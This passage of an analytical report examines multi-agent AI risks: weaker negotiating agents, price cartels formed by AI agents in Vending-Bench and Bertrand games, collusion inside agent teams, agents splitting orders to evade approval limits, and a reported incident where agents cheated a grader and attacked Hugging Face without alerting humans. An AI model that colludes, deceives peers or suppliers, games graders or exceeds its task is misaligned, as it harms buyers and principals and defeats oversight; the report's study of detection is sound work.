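Waiting for a person also has drawbacks, especially if the program is unusable overnight. The agents could have avoided most of them by running the winning version provisionally, keeping the other two and telling all three users that a decision was pending. The contest worked well for ending the fighting, but it was a bad way to choose a language. Anthropic's 98% covers both kinds of truce, so it measures how often Mythos 5 agents reached a truce, not how often they served their users.

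### What a weaker agent costs its principal

Project Deal shows what happens when people's agents differ in ability. Anthropic gave each of the 69 employees a budget of $100 and ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees carried out the trades from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

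People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, both sizeable differences when the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Part of this $5.55 gap probably reflects differences in the goods sold, since Anthropic estimates a gap of only $2.45 for the same item.

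The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A system that relies on complaints would therefore miss this kind of loss. Haiku's users may still have gained from trading, since the comparison shows only that Opus would have got them more.

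*The Automated but Risky Game* measured the gap by replacing one of two DeepSeek-R1 agents with a weaker model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* made a similar swap with newer models.

| Study | Weaker agent and its role | Cost to its principal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Haiku 4.5 selling | $2.68 less per item |
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Haiku 4.5 buying | $2.45 more per item |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | GPT-3.5 selling | 14.1% less |
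| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Qwen2.5-7B selling | 7.6% less |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Qwen2.5-14B selling | 6.9% less |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B buying | About 2.1% more |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Qwen2.5-14B buying | 1.1% more |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | GPT-5-mini buying from GPT-5.2 | 35.2% of the gain, against 37.9% for GPT-5.2 |

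The percentages in *The Automated but Risky Game* are shares of the price, so the effect on profit can be much larger. A seller who spends €80 on a product and normally sells it for €100 makes €20. If a weak agent gets 14.1% less, the price falls to €85.90 and the profit to €5.90, a drop of about 70%. The paper's percentages come from only 39 cases that every pairing completed, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive items dominate the results.

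A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of who gained more than the model's capability was. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got on average 40% of the gain from the deal with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the most capable Qwen model sold to other developers' best models, it kept only 27% of the gain. Project Deal used only Claude models, so it couldn't show differences between developers.

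The two studies also seem to disagree about how much instructions matter. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience levels in the prompts explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gain, among the factors the experiment varied. But those prompts gave both agents a figure for how much each would lose by waiting. An agent that knows the other loses heavily from delay has a concrete reason to hold out, which an instruction to be tough doesn't provide.

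A principal can therefore give an agent more patience than they have themselves. The café owner in the nine-day haggle had a pressing deadline, so a very patient agent might have got her a better price but made her miss the opening. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

### A market that rewards the first reply

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a larger market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked the businesses' agents questions and paid for one of their proposals. A customer's benefit U from a purchase was

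U = V × F − P,

where V is what the right purchase is worth to the customer and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the right meal is worth $24, buying it for $11 gives a benefit of $13. The same meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives a loss of $11.

When given the three best-matching businesses, agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results made their choices worse still. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

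The agents also favoured whichever proposal arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 agents hiring contractors, which chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

Accepting the first offer harms a customer only when a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit partly explains why longer lists of businesses lead to worse results, because agents then contact more unsuitable businesses and receive more poor early proposals. The habit would also harm good businesses that reply slowly, since a competitor could win their customers by answering faster without lowering its price or improving its service.

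## Collusion between sellers and inside a team

When sellers collude, their agents may serve their principals very well while the buyers bear the loss. This differs from a bad bargain, which harms at least one of the parties that made it. An assessor who checks only whether each agent did its job will therefore miss the collusion.

### What a cartel earns and what holds it together

Suppose several sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them €10 a unit. At a price of p euros, buyers want 30 − p units in total. They buy from the cheapest seller, or split evenly among the sellers if prices are equal. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

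If every seller charges €15, any one of them can take all the customers by charging €14.99. Undercutting continues until the price reaches €10. If the sellers acted together, they would choose €20, the price that maximises their joint profit, (p − 10)(30 − p).

| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | €10 | 20 | €0 | €200 |
| Cartel | €20 | 10 | €100 | €50 |

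The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. It is €200 under competition (½ × 20 × 20) and €50 under the cartel (½ × 10 × 10), so the cartel costs them €150. The sellers gain €100 of that, and the other €50 is lost because ten units that buyers valued above their cost stay unsold.

The assessor has to compare the outcome with the competitive price, or stop the sellers from talking and seeing one another's prices. Running one agent alone gives no useful baseline here, because a seller with no rivals would also charge €20.

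Each member of a cartel has a reason to cheat. With n sellers, each earns €100/n per period at the cartel price, but one that cuts its price by a cent takes almost the whole €100. Suppose the others answer with a permanent price war at €10, so the cheat earns nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to profit in the next period, compared with profit now. Keeping to the cartel price is then worth

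(100/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100 / (n(1 − δ)),

and undercutting is worth 100. The threat of a price war can therefore hold the cartel together exactly when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For a cartel to hold, the weight δ has to be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. If δ is 0.8, each of three sellers expects about €167 from staying in and €100 from cheating, so the cartel holds. With eight sellers, each expects only €62.50 from staying in, which is less than the €100 from cheating, so the cartel breaks.

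A "period" here is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond to it. Software that checks prices all day makes this very short. A seller that discounts future profit by 10% a year values tomorrow's profit at about 0.9997 of today's, which is enough in principle to support a cartel of more than 3,000 sellers. Real sellers must also allow for market changes and rivals leaving, but fast repricing clearly makes the condition easier to meet.

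The same condition applies to every cartel price above €10 and up to €20, because a lower price shrinks the gains from staying in the cartel and from cheating by the same proportion. The model shows that sellers can sustain a high price, but not which price they will choose or whether they will manage to coordinate on one. Sellers can coordinate on a price much more easily if they can talk to each other.

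Collusion is harder when sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models agents that differ in patience and finds that an impatient agent has a stronger incentive to deviate. Suppose two of three sellers have a weight of 0.9 and the third has 0.5. The third will stay in only if it expects at least €100 from doing so. With an equal share of the customers it expects €67, so it cheats. With half the customers it would expect €100 and stay, and the other two would still be far better off than in a price war. But equal prices split the customers evenly, so the sellers would need some other way to divide up the market.

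### From learning algorithms to language models

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept of algorithmic collusion to about 2015. The term covers independent pricing programs that learn to charge prices above the competitive level.

The best-known early result comes from Calvano and colleagues in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running score of how profitable each has been. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises their finding that such programs can learn to set prices above the competitive level in a repeated Bertrand market. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the others punished the cut for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. This is much as the cartel model predicts, except that the price war ended.

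Those programs needed a very long period of trial and error in a simple, unchanging market. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied a real market, German petrol stations, and inferred from pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors but not at local monopolies, and in places with two stations they rose only when both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that merely helped a station predict demand should have helped monopolies too.

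In a paper first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked whether LLM pricing agents reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and if so, why. Their agents, which used models such as GPT-4, quickly reached high prices, partly because they were trying to avoid starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

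An LLM doesn't need long training in a particular market, because it was already trained on a great deal of text about pricing and cartels. It can also write to its competitors, which a Q-learning program can't do.

Later research examines less uniform markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion between different language models, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also varies how much of their competitors' past prices agents can see. The question matters in practice because Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

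### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each aimed to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. Dividing the market this way could also keep an impatient seller in a cartel.

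Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed the prices. Anthropic also counts this as collusion.

The evidence from the private channel is strong, because the agents said what they were doing. The matched prices are harder to interpret, because sellers in the model above charge identical prices both at €10, where competition is fiercest, and at €20, where there is none. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, how many games it ran or which models played. Since every agent paid the same wholesale price, the gap between that price and the listed one would show how much buyers lost.

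Agents built on the same model might also match prices without responding to one another. They could all pick the same markup over a cost of 10, just as 18 of Anthropic's 30 coding agents picked the same branch name. Hiding the board would test whether the agents match prices independently or only when they can see it.

Anthropic suggests that similarity between agents can eliminate competition. This is plausible, because an agent that expects its rivals to reason as it does has less reason to think it can undercut them unnoticed. But similarity can also destroy cooperation. Anthropic's agents, which could communicate, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

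Knowing which round is last could lead agents to cheat on a collusive agreement from the start. Cheating in the last round can't be punished later. If everyone expects cheating in that round, threatening to punish cheating in the round before has no effect, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Varying the length of the game, and whether the agents know it, would show whether they reason this way.

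Tacit collusion is also among the fifteen risks that Huang and colleagues simulated, mostly in small numbers of runs.

### When equal prices count as collusion

For an economist, whether sellers are colluding depends mainly on why the price stays high. The economist Harrington, writing about artificial agents in 2018, defines collusion as sellers using strategies that reward one another for keeping the price above the competitive level and punish any seller that stops doing so. Matching prices don't prove collusion, since two petrol stations may charge the same price just because they have the same costs. A price well above cost doesn't prove it either, because a poorly designed agent might never try undercutting its rivals.

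An experimenter can look for the punishment directly. Suppose three agents all charge €16 for the product that costs €10, and the experimenter makes one of them charge €15 for a single round.

- If the other two drop to €11 for several rounds and then return to €16, they are punishing the cut, and the high price depends on that threat.
- If they stay at €16 and lose their customers, no threat supports the price, and an agent that learned to undercut would bring it down.
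- If they go to €15 and then undercut one another, the market is starting to compete.

An agent that immediately matches every price cut never starts a price war, but it removes the reward for cutting prices because customers have no time to switch sellers. A shop's promise to match any lower price can have the same effect. Identical prices can therefore occur under both fierce competition and a very stable cartel, and the price level distinguishes the two.

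Whether sellers have broken competition law depends on how they arrived at their prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a claimant has to prove some kind of agreement. Watching a competitor's price and matching it is not an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct doesn't by itself prove a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that a claimant must allege further facts that suggest an agreement. Courts call such facts "plus factors". Examples are private messages between rivals, or a price rise that would make sense for a firm only if it expected its rivals to follow.

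EU law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals do. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice accepted parallel prices as proof of a concerted practice only where nothing else could plausibly explain them.

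A later case, *Eturas* (2016), is closer to agents on a shared platform. The operator of a travel booking system sent the agencies using it a message about a cap on discounts. The Court allowed judges to presume that an agency which knew of the message had taken part in the collusion, even if it did not reply, unless it had objected or could offer other evidence against the presumption.

The table applies both views to agents that sell the product costing €10. The legal column describes how the law would normally treat firms that did the same things.

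| What the sellers do | In economics | In competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Match one another at €10 | Competition | Lawful |
| Hold €20 by watching and punishing price cuts, without any contact | Tacit collusion | Usually lawful |
| Agree on a floor of €20 in private messages and keep to it | Explicit collusion | Unlawful |
| Agree on a floor of €20, then break the agreement at once | A failed cartel | The agreement itself can be unlawful |

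Buyers lose the same €150 in the second and third rows, although only one of them is normally illegal. The law treats them differently because a court can order firms to stop exchanging messages, but it can't sensibly order a shop to ignore a competitor's prices.

That reason is weaker for software. Harrington argues that the law could prohibit certain pricing programs, because investigators can run a program under conditions they choose, which they can't do with a manager. LLM agents complicate the proposal, since the same agent may respond differently each time, and a small change in its instructions can alter its prices. Investigators would need to run the agent many times with the exact instructions the firm used.

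In the third row's case, a court would have to decide whether the agents' messages count as acts of the firms that deployed them, because agents aren't legal persons. Those firms may never have wanted a cartel or known that one existed.

### Cartels between vending machines

Agents have made explicit agreements of this kind in a simulated business. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, describes the set-up in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each agent starts with $500 and one vending machine and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

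Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in Arena to fix prices. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in which all three agents paid $1.50 for a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

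In the cartel model, each agent has an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose 300 customers each want one bottle and buy it from the cheapest machine. If the three agents keep to the price floor, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. If Sol alone charges one cent less, it sells all 300 and earns $192. Its customers still pay 64 cents above cost, so the end of an agreement doesn't immediately restore a competitive price.

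Sol also manipulated its competitors by using a false promise to get them to keep their prices high. The other two agents' principals lost sales, and in a real market they might also have faced legal trouble for the agreement.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 evidently did not act out of ignorance of the law. It had recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act before it moved towards similar coordination, including proposals to set price floors or divide the products between sellers. Dividing a market is generally just as illegal as fixing a price.

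The most recent result is more encouraging. In September 2026, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude. But the three met in only four Arena games, so cartels could still form in up to about 60% of such games. Although they didn't collude, all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

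### Whether training causes the cartels

Anthropic found that one component of Opus 4.7's training, which covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, had contributed to the misconduct. It left that component out when it trained Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models did. A later post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in ten, so the results suggest but do not establish that Fable 5 is more inclined to form them.

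Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 can't isolate the effect of the business training, because Anthropic made other changes between the two models, including training Opus 4.8 to follow Claude's constitution more closely, which might have reduced price fixing on its own. The clean test would be to train one model twice, with and without the business training, and put both versions in the same markets.

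Reduced skill is another possible explanation, since Opus 4.8 ran the business less well than its predecessor and forming a cartel takes some ability. But a model can do well without colluding. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 in its solo games, against $11,182 for Opus 5, and won three of its four Arena games without a cartel.

The training could also have been harmful only in combination with the agent's goal. Vending-Bench rewards only money, and the cartel model shows that a cartel makes money. An agent with the same training might behave differently if its instructions told it to obey competition law. Four groups of runs, one for each combination of training and instructions, would show how much each factor contributes.

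Whether a cartel forms also depends on which agents are in the market. When Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to initiate price collusion. If all three had been copies of Opus 4.8, none might have proposed it. A count of cartels therefore describes the group of agents. To learn about one model, an experimenter has to compare it with other models in the same role against the same rivals.

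### A checker that approves everything

When agents in a team that serves one principal collude, they harm the principal or the rest of the team, since there may be no outside customer to overcharge.

Suppose a firm has two coding agents that review each other's work. An agent earns 10 points when its own work passes and 4 points for finding a fault in its partner's work, and every piece of work contains a fault. If both approve everything, each earns 10 points a round. An agent that reports a fault earns 14 points once, but its partner then starts reporting faults in return, and from then on each earns only 4. If δ is again the weight on the next round, approving everything is at least as good when

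10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 4δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. The reviewers are in the same position as two sellers in a cartel, and the firm gets faulty code with two approvals on it.

The example is invented, and it assumes that the agents remember how their partner treated them. A reviewer may also approve everything without colluding, because it shares the author's blind spot or believed the author's assurances. Shen and colleagues saw a reviewing agent approve a plan to maximise misinformation, but one approval isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

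A firm could test for favouritism by planting 20 faults in work that the reviewer checks twice, once under its partner's name and once under a stranger's, with no memory of the first check. If the reviewer catches 16 faults under the stranger's name and 4 under its partner's, a shared blind spot can't explain the gap, because the faults are identical. If the name made no difference, a gap that wide in that direction would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 tests.

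A reviewer may favour an agent it has worked with before because it trusts that agent, not because the two are exchanging favours. Removing the reviewer's chance to benefit from the agent's goodwill, for example by never letting that agent review the reviewer's work, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring a subgroup that serves itself

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, first released in February 2026) studies subgroups of agents that put their own interests ahead of the team's. The agents schedule meetings, divide up software tasks, or route patients and supplies between hospital departments. They first exchange messages and then each choose an action. Because every task has an explicit joint score, the researchers can compare what the team achieved with what it could have achieved.

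Let F(x) be the joint score when the agents choose the combination of actions x, and let x* be the best cooperative combination. A coalition of two or more agents is Δ-collusive if its choices lead to an outcome x with

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ.

A team's regret is the difference between the value of the best plan and what the team achieves. If the best plan is worth 100 points and the team gets 88, its regret is 12. When the best plan is too hard to find, the researchers instead compare against what the team achieves under normal conditions.

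A team can lose points through incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues also measure who loses. An agent's regret is the amount it could have gained by changing its action while the others kept theirs. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the members. If two members have regrets of 1 and 3 and three outsiders have regrets of 6, 7 and 8, the advantage is 7 − 2 = 5, so the members did much better for themselves than the outsiders did. An LLM judge separately scores the messages from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion).

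The hospital tasks show why the team's score isn't enough to detect collusion. One agent controls the shared supplies. When a coalition that included this agent tried to benefit itself discreetly, its members had very low regret, between 0.02 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, no higher than without a coalition. Coalitions of ordinary departments that tried the same thing did worse for themselves, with regrets of 0.2 to 0.32, because they controlled too little.

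### Agents that plan to collude and then don't

Nakamura and colleagues gave a private channel to two randomly chosen members of a team without telling them to collude. They tested 19 models this way and compared each result with that of the same team using only a public channel.

| Change after adding a private channel | No instruction to collude | Instruction to serve the coalition |
|---|---|---|
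| The coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Without an instruction, the advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but tossing a coin for each model would give 11 or more rises about a third of the time. The average change across all models was +0.31, with a margin of error from −0.52 to +1.19. The judge's score rose more reliably, by 0.51 points on average (0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as mainly talk.

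Even the agents' messages may be more innocent than the term "collusion" suggests. On one of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one published example, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Two colleagues with a private line would naturally write such messages. The private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra capacity from the effect of secrecy. Giving the same two agents a second public channel would be a useful control.

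The evidence was stronger for GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers ran on 50 versions of the task, up from 10. The private channel raised the coalition's advantage by 2.18 on average (0.07 to 4.30). The researchers call this finding exploratory because they chose the model for its large effect in the first round, which made a positive result more likely.

Agents instructed to collude often planned to do so but then chose actions that didn't benefit them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi K2 agents, for example, passed up better actions and gained no significant advantage from their plans, even when they were allowed to choose before everyone else.

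Poor coordination is a more likely explanation for the colluders' failures than cheating. A cartel member cheats because it gains from it, but the instructions here told both colluders to maximise the coalition's joint reward. When they tried to influence outsiders by claiming authority or trading favours, both sometimes went for the same attractive task and incurred the penalty for duplication. In the worst cases, their regret rose to more than two and a half times its level without these tactics. A simple instruction to maximise the coalition's reward also increased the coalition's advantage more than instructions that encouraged deception.

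The limited evidence so far doesn't show that more capable agents are more likely to carry out their plans, as they might be if clumsiness is what protects the team. Without an instruction to collude, larger models tended to gain less from a private channel than smaller ones. Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage with or without an instruction, although it formed a cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. The agents in *COLOSSEUM* start from a joint score and the vending agents from their own bank balances, so a model's behavior in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in the other.

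An auditor who reads only the messages will accuse some agents whose plans had no effect, and will miss agents that gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary text, so a harmless-looking log doesn't rule out an agreement. Measuring actions avoids these problems, but *COLOSSEUM* assumes that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition. A team of six has 56 possible coalitions of two to five members. An auditor who tested every one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, should expect about three false alarms even if nobody is colluding.

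## Getting round rules by acting together

A group of agents can defeat the purpose of a rule that each of them obeys. Suppose a café chain wants a manager to look at any large purchase, so it limits each of its three purchasing agents to spending €10,000 without approval. The agents buy a €27,000 espresso bar by each placing a €9,000 order. The payment system checks each order separately and accepts all three, so no manager sees the purchase until the bar arrives.

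If x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are the amounts the agents spend on the bar, the system checks that

x<sub>1</sub> ≤ 10,000, x<sub>2</sub> ≤ 10,000 and x<sub>3</sub> ≤ 10,000,

but the chain wanted

x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> ≤ 10,000.

The system's check allows €30,000 in total, and each additional agent raises that by €10,000. The chain could cut each agent's limit to €3,333, but then an agent would need approval for an ordinary €5,000 fridge. Adding up all the agents' spending wouldn't show whether they had got round the limit, because three unrelated €9,000 orders for coffee beans, chairs and van repairs may be what the limit was meant to allow. Somebody has to look at the orders together to judge whether they are related.

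A group of agents can defeat the purpose of some rules even when every agent obeys them. These rules concern totals, combinations of facts, or who may do which part of a job. For example, a firm may forbid agents to approve their own payments, but two agents can approve each other's payments without breaking the rule. Other rules, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the firm, hold for the group if every agent obeys them.

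### Planned and accidental evasion

Three orders of €9,000 don't show whether any agent meant to avoid the manager. The agents may have agreed to split the price so that none of them had to wait for approval, in which case they colluded against the chain. One agent may have made the plan and asked its two peers to order some fittings, without mentioning the total. Or the chain may have put one agent in charge of machines, another of furniture and another of plumbing, and each ordered its part of the bar in the normal way. In that last case, no agent meant to avoid approval, but €27,000 still left the account without it.

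Changing the limit and rerunning the purchase would help tell these cases apart. With a limit of €14,000, agents that fit their orders to the limit need only two, of €13,500 each. Agents that divide the work by category will still place three orders of €9,000. An assessor should also run one agent alone. If it asks for approval to buy the whole bar, dividing the work caused the evasion. If it places three small orders, the chain has a single-agent problem and a badly written limit.

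Sometimes people plan how the agents will act together. According to Anderson, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that the hacking group GTG-1002 had divided a cyber-espionage campaign among Claude agents.

### Five requests for one calendar

Private information can leak in the same way as the chain's money. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings for a professor and several students. In one experiment, an adversary got the students' agents to ask the professor's agent about one weekday each, then combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's week. Either every agent used GPT-5.4, or one used Claude Opus 4.8 and the others GPT-5.4.

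The professor's agent revealed when the professor was free and named the events on the calendar in every run with both sets of models. The adversary reconstructed the full week in 60% of runs with one set and 30% with the other. In the remaining runs, the professor's agent still leaked the information, but the students' agents made mistakes when they recorded the answers or passed them on.

Part of this harm is an ordinary single-agent fault, because an agent can arrange a meeting without revealing what its principal is doing at other times. To measure what splitting the request among agents added, an assessor would have one student's agent ask about all five days. If the professor's agent answered just as readily, the adversary did not need to split the request. If it refused, the five separate requests got round a limit that works against a single agent.

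The professor's agent took part in all five conversations, so in principle it could have noticed the pattern. But five students might also ask about five different days for innocent reasons, and the agent could not see the incriminating fact that one person would receive all the answers.

Agents did better when a single request looked suspicious. In another experiment, a student wanted a mutual acquaintance to host a gathering and invite a particular person, without revealing that the student was behind the invitation. The invitation reached the target in only 10% to 20% of runs. The student's role stayed secret in 10% of runs when all agents used GPT-5.4, and in none when the acquaintance's agent used Opus 4.8, because that agent disclosed it. Many attempts failed earlier, when the student's own agent refused to send the request. Chugh and colleagues rightly warn that such refusals are unreliable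 and that one success could be life-threatening. Agents can also refuse only what they recognise as harmful, and the calendar requests contained very little sign of harm.

Honest agents can also fail when their conversations are kept separate. The professor's agent had to arrange one meeting with three, five or seven teaching assistants. When an Opus 4.8 agent could not see its other conversations while replying to an assistant, every run failed. In some runs the agents exchanged messages without ever agreeing, and in others the assistants booked different times. When the agent could see all its conversations, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. The models and the task were the same, so the separation almost certainly caused the failures.

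A peer can also persuade an agent to break a constraint. In tests by Chugh and colleagues, agents were supposed to keep their principals' existing appointments, but a peer sometimes falsely claimed that one had been cancelled. This deception worked in every run when all agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when the group included Opus 4.8. The difference may overstate Opus's resistance, because the researchers had refined their attacks on the GPT-5.4 agents.

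### Twelve hundred agents that were meant to work alone

In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, many of the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Investigators from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

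OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

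The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the test. Within hours, the agents had a way to get correct answers without solving their tasks, but they believed the grader would check their methods and fail them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

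The group was organised, though not always well. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Agents could ask their peers to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

Once the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined. Because of the selection problem that Anderson raised, this figure doesn't show how likely agents in general are to attack a company when their peers do. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, and many had been looking for a way to cheat when they found the board.

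The interaction between agents very probably made the harm larger. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, and hundreds of agents joined only after one of them had found a way in. However, there is no run of agents working alone to compare this with. A rerun with the message board closed would provide one, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model, and METR could not query it.

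### Why they joined, and one that refused

METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table gives the main reasons, and most agents had more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
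| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

These counts are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting and METR had no time to check it in detail. METR also noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, so it may have described their motives too kindly.

Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the attack. One agent acknowledged the limit and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

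At least one agent recognised what another agent was doing as malicious and decided to stay away from it. A different agent carried on with the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it saw serious ethical risks in doing so.

The group could restrain its members as well as encourage them. When one agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent accepted the veto. Yet the peer was one of the leading participants in the attack, so it evidently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers.

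No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 agent records, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

In DeepMind's study of 100 mathematical agents, by contrast, 24 reported or opposed the cheating. The difference fits Anderson's suggestion about selection, because all of DeepMind's agents had access to the shared library from the start. But these agents also had an explicit warning against cheating and ran on a different model, so selection may not fully explain the difference.

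### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Some agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little working time left, and could be insistent. When one agent tried to postpone its experiment, a peer told it that its task was already lost and that the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead.

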